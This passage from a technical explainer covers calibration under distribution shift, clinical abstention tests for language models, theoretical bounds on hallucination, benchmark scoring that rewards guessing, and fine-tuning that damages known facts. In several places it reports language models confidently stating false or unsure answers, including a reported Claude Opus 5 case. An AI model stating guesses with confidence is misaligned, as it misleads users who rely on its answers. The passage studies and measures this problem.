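Before the correction, the model is underconfident by 9 points on familiar inputs and overconfident by 1 point on shifted ones. Afterwards, it is calibrated on familiar inputs but overconfident by 10 points on shifted ones, because the correction removed the underconfidence that had been offsetting the effect of the shift.

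The older account therefore needs a qualification. Shift tends to push confidence above accuracy, but calibration error can rise or fall depending on whether the model was overconfident or underconfident beforehand. A low calibration error on shifted data may only mean that the model's earlier underconfidence offset the effect of the shift, so a developer should compare the drop in accuracy with the drop in confidence. A developer should also count confident errors separately, because Hekler and colleagues report only average calibration.

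That count matters most when the fitted temperature is below 1, because it then raises confidence in every answer, including the wrong ones. In one example from *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), researchers fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and used them on another. The average calibration error changed little and in no consistent direction, but confidence in wrong answers consistently rose. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that a temperature fitted on clear satellite images left one model's calibration error at about 40% under moderate cloud, and that temperature scaling became harmful under heavier cloud.

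### Why the medical results differ

Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned four of the architectures on medical images, starting from networks already trained on ImageNet. The four datasets contained 780 breast ultrasound images, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 pictures of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans. ResNet and ConvNeXt, which both use convolutions, were more accurate and better calibrated than the Vision Transformer and BEiT on every dataset. The age of the architecture mattered less than it had on ImageNet.

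The shift tests covered only the skin lesions, using 15 kinds of corruption that included black corners and written characters. Under these corruptions, the newer models no longer behaved unusually. Calibration error rose along with the error rate in every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. ConvNeXt still had the lowest calibration error, while BEiT's rose the least.

Since the same architectures behaved differently on the two kinds of image, architecture alone can't explain the ImageNet results. Hekler and colleagues attribute them to training, especially earlier training on large numbers of similar pictures. Those pictures include many of the everyday objects and animals that make up most of ImageNet, but far fewer skin lesions. The medical datasets were also smaller, with fewer and less balanced classes. Fine-tuning on so few images may have removed the underconfidence that protected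 the newer models, but no experiment separated these possible causes. A good result on everyday photographs is therefore weak evidence about a medical model, even one with the same architecture.

### Clinical questions with information missing

Most medical examination questions contain enough information to answer them and list the right answer among the options, but a patient's record may lack the information needed. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 500 multiple-choice questions and asked for a numerical confidence with each answer.

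One test added warnings to the questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Confidence hardly changed. For GPT-4o, the strongest warning lowered it from 91% to 90%. But the questions were still complete and accuracy stayed about the same, so good calibration did not require lower confidence.

Their other test replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". This is similar to giving a classifier an input that belongs to none of the classes it knows, except that here the model can abstain.

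| Model | Chose to abstain | Average stated confidence | Wrong answers with confidence above 80%, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 87% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 99.8% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 69% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 97% | 83% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o but made fewer than half as many confident errors, because its stated confidence was lower. On the original questions, GPT-5's rate of confident errors was 3%. Llama 3's average stated confidence was 97%, but the average probability of its chosen option was 28%, barely above the 25% expected from an even split among four options.

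The abstention rates are hard to interpret because the question still contained all the information needed to answer it. A model that worked out the answer but did not find it in the list might reasonably have rejected "insufficient information" as false too.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested newer models and avoided this problem by using the option "None of the other answers is correct". On 200 questions from the same collection, the models chose a wrong option 25% to 41% of the time, compared with 62% or more in the earlier study. Both the wording and the models changed between the studies, so the comparison doesn't show how much the models improved.

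Afrasyab also deleted the clinical description of the patient from 100 medical licensing exam questions and added an option stating that there wasn't enough information to answer. Grok 4.3 still chose a diagnosis or other specific answer 10% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 15%, GPT-5.5 17% and Claude Opus 4.8 20%. The instructions told the models that such an option might be right, so they may abstain less often without that hint. The test recorded only the chosen option, not how confident the model was.

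The same deletion failed on the other collection, where the models chose a specific answer 86% to 92% of the time. Those questions are short, and many remain answerable after the deletion. A high answer rate is a sign of failure only if the remaining text is insufficient to answer the question.

In free conversation, the choice of judge adds further uncertainty. Afrasyab removed the second half of the last message in 50 medical conversations and had four language models judge whether each reply recognised that something was missing. GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own replies unduly definite, while the three judges from other companies put the figure at 30%. On a sample of 50 replies from all the models, the judges approved 66% to 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. Some of the shortened messages were still answerable, so not every definite reply was a mistake.

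### Choosing shifts that resemble the intended use

Suppose a developer has trained a skin-lesion classifier on photographs made with hospital equipment and wants to offer it to family doctors, who will use their phones. The developer should first list what will differ, then check the list against a few hundred of the doctors' own pictures, which don't need labels yet. Cancers make up a smaller share of the cases family doctors see, so the mix of classes will change. Phones produce different lighting and colours, so known types of lesion will look unfamiliar. Some pictures will show insect bites, which belong to none of the model's classes.

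To test the change in mix, the developer can reweight the results on existing held-out data to match cancer rates across the range that family doctors report. Testing the other two changes requires new pictures with labels that a specialist has confirmed.

Real phone pictures make a better test than artificial distortions. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues warn that findings on artificial shifts don't always hold for realistic ones (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025). Their tests used changes such as new scanners, tissue stains and geographical locations. If no labelled phone pictures exist, the developer can leave one hospital, camera or type of lesion out of training and use it as the test, much as Li and Hoiem did with breeds. Holding out random pictures wouldn't work, because every hospital and camera would still appear in training. When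 the test combines several hospitals, the developer should check the results for each one separately, since a model can gain accuracy by recognising the hospital.

Artificial blur is worth adding if the doctors' phones produce it, and it should match the strength found in their pictures. To test inputs that belong to no known class, the developer should collect pictures of things doctors might send by mistake, such as bites, scars and tattoos. If the system also reads patients' notes and the test removes part of them, a clinician should confirm that the remaining text no longer supports an answer before the developer counts a definite answer as an error.

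The developer should fix the confidence threshold before looking at the results, then run each test with and without temperature scaling. The developer should also test on familiar data, because Roschewitz and colleagues found that improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar inputs. Li and Hoiem suggest choosing the temperature using a small validation set sampled differently from the training data. The developer can't reuse the images from that set in the final test.

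Each kind of shift needs its own count of confident errors, with enough examples to make the count informative. If a model makes no confident errors on n independent examples, its true rate of such errors could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. Finding none on 30 insect bites is therefore compatible with a rate of 10%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 examples.

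## False statements from language models trained on true text

A language model can give a false answer to an ordinary question. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

False text in the training data can cause a language model to give confident false answers, but models also give them when all the text is true. Some facts appear too rarely for the model to learn them, and later training on new facts can make it worse at recalling old ones.

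### The next word as a label

The first stage of training, pretraining, is supervised learning in which the text supplies its own labels. The sentence "Mia Holdner was born on 1 April" gives one training example for each word. For the last word, the input is "Mia Holdner was born on 1" and the label is "April". The model gives a probability to every possible next word and has the same loss as a classifier, −ln p for the word that actually came next. (Models really predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but this makes no difference here.)

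The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The losses for the words therefore add up to minus the logarithm of the sentence's probability, so training raises the probability of the sentences in the text. The label "April" is correct because it records which word came next. But no training example is a false sentence marked as false.

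If a person's birthday appears many times in the training text, the model can lower its loss by giving that date a high probability. The model also learns that a date follows "was born on", even for people whose birthdays never appear. Across many such people, the loss is lowest when the model spreads its probability over the dates about as evenly as real birthdays are spread, or roughly 1/365 each.

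### Generating a statement and judging its validity

A language model can avoid stating falsehoods by always answering "I don't know" or by only reciting its error-free training text, but either way it will be bad at predicting new text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved a lower bound on the errors of models that predict new text well. Their proof turns the language model into a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid.

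Call the set of valid statements V and the set of plausible false ones E. Half of the classifier's test consists of statements from the training distribution, all of them valid. The other half consists of errors picked at random from E, each with the same chance. The classifier accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

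err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | Chance that a statement generated by the language model is false |
| err_iiv | Share of test statements that the classifier misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") |
| \|V\|/\|E\| | Number of valid statements divided by number of errors, which is small when a question has many wrong answers |
| δ | Difference between the model's output and the training text in how often a statement's probability is above 1/\|E\| |

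The classifier can err by accepting a false statement or rejecting a valid one. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the language model generates an accepted one with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The argument for rejected valid statements uses calibration. When δ is small, the model puts about as much probability below the threshold as the training text does. Valid statements below the threshold can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total probability, so the rest of the probability below the threshold falls on errors.

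Take one person whose birthday is missing from the training text. There are 365 possible dates, of which one is right and 364 are wrong. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each date 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier rejects every date, including the right one, so it misjudges the valid half of the test and err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then

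2 · 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 = 99.7%

which is almost exactly the model's real error rate of 364/365.

Suppose the model instead answers "I don't know", which counts as valid, while the training text always gives a date. The model makes no errors, but δ is 1, because all of the model's output is above the threshold and none of the training text is. The bound falls below zero, so it excludes no error rate. A model can therefore avoid these errors if it stops matching the training text.

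Let δ be the difference between the probability a model assigns to outputs it rates above a threshold and the probability those outputs have in the training distribution. If the model assigns them too little probability, it can lower its loss by multiplying all their probabilities by one number and rescaling the rest. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the steepness of the loss with respect to that number, so pretraining should bring δ close to zero in any model flexible enough to make the adjustment. A small δ is a weaker condition than calibration at every level of confidence because it concerns a single threshold.

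### Facts that appear only once

The size of err_iiv depends on what the model has to learn. Correct spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the text, so a model can distinguish "greetings" from "greatings" even in sentences that weren't in its training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so the error rate depends on how many of them the text leaves out.

The training text can be used to estimate how often a new birthday statement will concern a birthday that the text lacks. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the text are about people whose birthday appears only once. If someone deletes one birthday statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text lacks that birthday. The next new birthday statement from the same source has about the same chance of concerning a birthday missing from the full text. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. For the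 missing birthdays, the model can only spread its probability over dates that are nearly all wrong, so it should make errors on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

In the exact theorem, s is the share of the N training examples that state a fact seen exactly once, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

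The third term makes the guarantee weak for small datasets. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates and δ at zero, the proven minimum error rate is 18% for 100 million examples but only 7.7% for one million. But the bound is close to the best possible. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model whose error rate is at most slightly above s. The error rate weights each question by how often it appears in the training distribution, so users who ask mostly about obscure people will see more errors.

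The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, and false text would probably make matters worse. It also assumes that the model is roughly calibrated, which is likely after pretraining and before any further training, and that the right answers are random and independent of one another. If people called Noël were often born in December, for example, a model could do somewhat better than the theorem allows.

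In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the result, without questions or abstention. They point out that their proof gives no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic or in facts that appear several times in the training text, such as the titles of books and articles. Yet language models have often invented references. The 2026 paper suggests that the cause may be a poor model, which is the approximation error of the first section. Its example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Such a model can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". If both are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it learns from.

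In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the link between rare facts and errors. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts and varied how often the facts were repeated. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the bound because miscalibration rose too. The experiment mixes two causes of error, since a bigram model can attach one film's director to another film's cast even when both facts are common.

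They then repeated as little as 5% of the training examples to make the models less calibrated. This cut false statements by up to 40% while accuracy stayed about the same. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight settings tested, which supports the theorem's claim that calibration is part of the cause.

### An unlikely answer in a confident sentence

The calibrated model in the supplement memorises every fact it has seen. For a fact it hasn't seen, it abstains as often as the training text does and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the possible answers. Suppose "I don't know" is the answer to 10% of the birthday questions in the text. For an unseen birthday, the model then gives "I don't know" a probability of 10% and each date about 0.25%, so it answers with a date 90% of the time. The user reads "She was born on 15 June", with no sign that the model gave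 that date a probability of about 0.25%.

The sentence giving the false birthday sounds certain because the training text states birthdays that way. People seldom write "she was born on 15 June, though I am only guessing", so the model is unlikely to write it either. The wording therefore expresses high confidence even though the model assigned the date a very low probability. By the definition used for classifiers, this is not a confident error at any sensible threshold, but the user will take it for one.

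A developer can tell the two apart by asking the model the same question repeatedly. If the answers vary, as DeepSeek-V3's three dates did, the model probably assigned a low probability to each. If the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, it assigns that answer a high probability, and a missing fact doesn't fully explain the error. The developer should then look for false statements in the training text, a misleading association, or damage from fine-tuning.

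Asking a model to rate its own confidence works less well. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two small models answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. On one set of questions, the calibration error was 49 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 57 points for Llama-3.2-3B. When they replaced wrong answers with the right ones before asking for the rating, the stated confidence sometimes dropped sharply. Adjusting ten internal components, mostly in the middle and later layers, reduced the calibration errors to 11 and 2 points.

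Larger models also have the problem. Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

Papers on overconfident language models measure different kinds of confidence. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses assigned confidence, and counts a wrong multiple-choice answer as overconfident if the model gave it a probability of at least 50%. A model's stated confidence can be far above the probability it assigns, as with Llama 3 8B in the previous section's medical test, so a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

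### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers. This stage could get it to answer "I don't know" when its probability is spread over many answers. Its output would then no longer match the pretraining text, so the theorem would not imply that it must make errors. Abstaining can also be easier than answering. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can decline every question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to estimate its confidence in each answer.

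Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage models from saying "I don't know". Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, because at least one possible answer always has some chance of being right. Of ten widely used tests they examined, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors scored 5 or 6.

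OpenAI's models GPT-5-mini and o4-mini show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini attempted nearly every question and scored 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

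Kalai and colleagues use the term "open-rubric" for questions that state how answers will be scored. To see whether such questions would encourage developers to reduce errors, they tested four leading models from late 2025 on SimpleQA with and without a consistency check. With this check, the model answers twice and judges whether the answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and abstains if they don't. The table shows the results for questions that didn't mention the scoring. The shares of wrong answers come from subtracting rounded scores, so they may be off by a point.

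| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. But it lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason not to use it.

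The check improved every model's score with open rubrics, where the question includes the penalty for errors. With no penalty, a version of the check that picks the better of the two answers raised accuracy by one or two points. With a penalty of one point per error, scores rose by 3 to 12 points per 100 questions.

They also tried penalties of 3 and 9 points per error, which make an answer worthwhile only if it is more than 75% or 90% likely to be right. Without the check, all four models had negative scores at both penalties, worse than the zero a model would get by always abstaining. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, with one exception, but not enough. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that more than a tenth of the answers a model gave were marked wrong.

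Some of those answers may have been right. At a penalty of 9, one faulty reference answer cancels nine correct responses, and the grader, a language model, could also make mistakes. At a penalty of 3, grading mistakes alone would have to affect a quarter of the attempted answers to make the score negative, which is much less likely.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise a method that reduces errors. It doesn't show that these scores caused the models to guess, since developers may have other reasons to prefer models that answer, such as users' preferences. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use.

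### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Developers often fine-tune a model on questions with correct answers, some of which contain facts it didn't learn in pretraining. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects the facts the model had already learned. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times, preceded by different example questions. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and as highly known if its most likely answer was right every time.

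The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it did learn them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in a straight line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known facts learned) − 8.3 · (unknown facts learned)

Accuracy is in percent, and both quantities in brackets are shares of the whole training set. If half of the training examples are unknown facts, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

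The damage to well-known facts could be much larger. The next table compares a model trained only on highly known facts with one trained only on unknown facts. The test questions cover highly known facts that were in neither training set.

| Training facts | Accuracy when training stops early | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% |

All the answers in the training data were correct. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then. Removing those facts from the training data also worked.

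In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models to find the cause. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other known facts. In the first one or two passes through the training data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%. As it then learned the new facts, accuracy fell to 78%.

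In a control without the unknown facts, accuracy on the test facts stayed stable and ended at 96%, so the unknown facts caused the drop in accuracy, not fine-tuning itself. Two larger models showed the same pattern.

A developer can run the same check by collecting questions that the model answers correctly before fine-tuning and asking them again afterwards. If accuracy has fallen, fine-tuning the original model again without the unknown facts shows whether they are responsible. The experiments count wrong answers but don't record confidence, so the developer should also measure how many of the new wrong answers have confidence above the chosen threshold.

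### Interference between similar names

One possible cause is that the model lacks room, so new facts displace old ones. Another is interference, in which a new fact disturbs old facts that the model represents in a similar way. Kaplan and colleagues distinguished the two by inventing places and assigning each to a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

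The model learned all the invented facts, whether they used name-like places or random identifiers. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, the loss was between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. If the model had simply run out of capacity, accuracy would have fallen by similar amounts in both cases.

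They also tested degrees of similarity by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of a random identifier. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled its representations of real cities. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy |
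|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

To explain the pattern, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's memory as one large table of numbers that links a vector for each subject, its key k, to a vector for each answer, u. One training step on a new fact, with subject j and answer a, changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by about

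η · [u_y · (u_a − ū)] · [k_j · k_h]

Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The last bracket measures the overlap between the two subjects. Suppose that in a step teaching "Bergadena is in Greece", the terms before that bracket multiply to 0.01 when y is Greece. If Bergadena's overlap with Milan is 0.7, the score of "Greece" for Milan rises by 0.007. If the step instead taught the location of an identifier whose overlap with Milan is 0.05, the score would rise by 0.0005. After enough steps like the one for Bergadena, "Greece" can score higher than "Italy" for Milan, and the model outputs that Milan is in Greece.

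The effects of many new facts partly cancel, because they favour different countries. What remains grows with the square root of S, the sum of the squared overlaps between the old subject and all the new ones:

chance of forgetting ≈ g(m / (η · √(S/d)))

In this formula, m is the right answer's lead over its closest rival before fine-tuning, d is the number of dimensions in the vectors, and g is a decreasing function. A fact is safer if its right answer had a large lead, and more at risk if the learning rate is high or there are many similar new facts.

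The formula correctly ranks the four kinds of name by how much damage they do, but it doesn't fit all the amounts. If the measured similarities were the overlaps, S would be about 0.45² × 1,000,000, or 200,000, for a million random identifiers. For 10,000 name-like places, S can't exceed 10,000, since no overlap is above 1. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage than the names, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10 for the names. The measured similarity probably includes something that all the model's representations share and that causes no interference. Kaplan and colleagues present the formula as a qualitative account.

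### Self-distillation

Interference suggests limiting how far the model's outputs move during fine-tuning. In self-distillation, the developer first trains the model briefly on known facts, so that it learns the question format, and keeps a frozen copy. Training then continues on all the facts with the loss

next-word loss + λ · divergence between the frozen copy's word probabilities and the model's

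The added term is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge. The model can still raise the probability of a new answer, but training penalizes every other change in its outputs. Kaplan and colleagues set λ to 1.

Accuracy on the known test facts then fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned new facts almost as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, to within 1.5 points. In the experiment with 10,000 name-like places, a penalty on changes to the weights left the drop in accuracy near 10 points unless the penalty was so strong that the model learned fewer of the new facts.

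The internal representations of the real places also shifted less with either self-distillation or random identifiers (about 5%) than under ordinary training on name-like places (about 11%). This agrees with the interference account.

If the model doesn't need to learn the new facts, a simpler option is to update only the attention layers and freeze the rest. When Kaplan and colleagues did this, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and its accuracy on the known test facts stayed at 93%.

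They also tried both methods on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from the peak, self-distillation by 1.7 and attention-only training by 0.9. Another language model judged how well the fine-tuned models followed instructions. It preferred their responses to a reference 50.5% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training. All these models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the largest models is uncertain.

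### Whether fine-tuning teaches a habit of answering

An older explanation is that fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know teaches it to answer whether or not it knows the answer, because every example rewards a definite answer even when the model has no basis for one. Gekhman and colleagues described this as a common conjecture when they began their study.

Kaplan and colleagues consider their results hard to reconcile with the idea that training teaches a model a habit of answering. Random identifiers are as unknown to the model as invented names, and training rewards a definite answer equally in both cases, yet only the names made the model much less accurate on facts it already knew. This is good evidence about known facts, but a habit of answering wouldn't necessarily cause errors there, since the model should answer when it knows the answer. The habit should make the model guess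 instead of saying "I don't know" when it can't answer a question, and the experiment included no such questions. Both explanations could therefore be right, each for a different kind of error.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes evidence for this tendency. In a 2024 paper, Katie Kang and others found that when fine-tuned models met unfamiliar questions, they imitated the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data. If so, pairing those examples with "I don't know" should make a model abstain more often.

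Dang and colleagues ran experiments using 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a main subject of study. They taught a model the facts about 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it on questions about both known and unknown people. When all the fine-tuning questions about universities concerned unknown people, the model's accuracy on known people's universities fell by more than half, while its accuracy on other types of question fell less.

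The share of unknown facts within a type mattered more than their total number. Even a few unknown facts did severe damage if the training data contained no known facts of the same type, and keeping the known facts greatly reduced the harm. Kaplan and colleagues always included known facts in training, so they probably didn't test the worst case, where all the facts of a type are unknown.

Dang and colleagues found that the damage coincided with a change in attention. A model trained on unknown facts gave less weight to the person's name when producing the answer, and so relied more on the rest of the question. Adding a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values reduced errors on questions of the affected type. They also trained the model on unknown facts in one reasoning task and tested it on variants of that task to see how the damage spreads.

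| Wording of the test task | Meaning of the test task | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 25.6% |
| Similar | Same | 18.8% |
| Similar | Different | 16.6% |
| Different | Same | 6.7% |
| Different | Different | 5.9% |

Shared wording spread the damage much more than shared meaning did, as if the model had learned that the name is of little use after certain words. Such a habit can't explain the difference between Bergadena and the random identifiers, because those questions differed only in the name. Similar names and similar wording may well cause the same kind of error in separate ways.

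Dang and colleagues also trained a model on unknown facts first and then on known facts, which made up the last 20% of the examples. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts. Mixing the same examples in random order worked less well. A developer who has to teach a model new facts can therefore reduce the harm by ending the training with familiar ones, though most of this evidence comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

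### Error and abstention rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the percentage of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score. The table lists the most accurate model in each of three 2026 editions of the leaderboard.

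| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer or partly right | Wrong, as a share of all that were not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (spring) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (late 2026) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The share of wrong answers fell by two thirds within the year. The improvement may be larger than it looks, because Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy from the current version of the test, introduced in October. But most of the improvement came from greater knowledge. When Claude Fable 5.2 didn't give a right answer, it still gave a wrong one more often than it abstained or was partly right. With these answers it would score 43 points per 100 questions at a penalty of 3 per error, but −29 at a penalty of 9, where always abstaining would again be better. The test doesn't tell models about such penalties,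 so Fable 5.2 might abstain more if its instructions included them.

The last column of the table shows what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, 4%, so they almost always declined to answer when they didn't have the right answer. A model doesn't need much knowledge to get a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the next lowest, 8%.

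Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but it would rank higher on accuracy alone.

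## Choosing a remedy that fits the cause

Abstaining helps when a language model lacks a fact, because the model then spreads its probability over many answers. It does little for an image classifier that is 99.9% confident that every cow on sand is a camel. To stop that classifier from relying on the background, the developer needs to change the training data, the loss or at least the last layer of the network.

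### Collecting minority examples

The most direct remedy for a spurious feature is to break its link with the label. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) made several versions of Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, varying how often the background matched the bird. The table shows how a ResNet-50 trained on each version did on its worst group of test pictures.

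| Training pictures with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 38.4% |
| 95% | 73.8% |
| 50% | 91.9% |

At 50%, the background gives no information about the bird, so relying on it no longer lowers the training loss. More pictures from the original source would only repeat the original correlation between background and bird.

A developer who can't find more minority examples can balance the groups by discarding majority ones. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 training pictures, so four groups of that size use only 224 of the 4,795. In a comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, training on a random subset with equal groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, against 74.9% for training on the full set. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, which probably explains why so few pictures were enough. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words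 such as "never" often go with the label "contradiction", equal groups raised worst-group accuracy only from 65.9% to 68.9%.

Shrinking the training set without balancing it lowers accuracy on the worst group. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, found that networks trained on small random subsets of Waterbirds kept a high average accuracy while their worst-group accuracy fell substantially. Some methods that select difficult examples weakened the link between background and label, but did not reliably improve worst-group accuracy.

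### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, keeps all the examples but changes what training minimises. In place of the average loss over all examples, Sagawa and colleagues minimise

max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

Suppose a majority group holds 95% of the examples and has an average loss of 0.1, while a minority group holds 5% and has an average loss of 1. Standard training minimizes the overall average loss, which falls by 0.0475 if the majority's loss is halved and by 0.025 if the minority's is. Under group DRO, which minimizes the highest group loss, reducing the majority's loss doesn't help until the minority's has fallen to the same level.

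Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises the few minority examples, because their training loss then disappears. On CelebA, the photographs of blond and dark-haired celebrities, a network trained with group DRO and ordinary regularisation got every training picture right. Its worst-group accuracy on test pictures was 41.1%, the same as with standard training.

Group DRO therefore needs strong weight decay or early stopping to keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Under standard training, both lowered worst-group accuracy, because misclassifying the minority adds least to the average loss. With strong weight decay, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 86.7% under group DRO and 37.8% under standard training. With early stopping, it was 88.3% and 25.0%. Group DRO's average accuracy was two to three points lower than that of standard training.

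Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. With group DRO and strong weight decay, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group in Waterbirds and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues suggest adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant that the developer tunes. This adds about C/7.5 for the smallest group, which has 56 pictures, and C/59 for the largest, which has 3,498.

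Group DRO requires someone to record the spurious feature for every training example. That is a lot of work for a large dataset, and impossible if nobody knows what the feature is.

### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid labelling the training set by group. They train an ordinary network for a limited time and list the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second network on the whole set, repeating each listed example many times.

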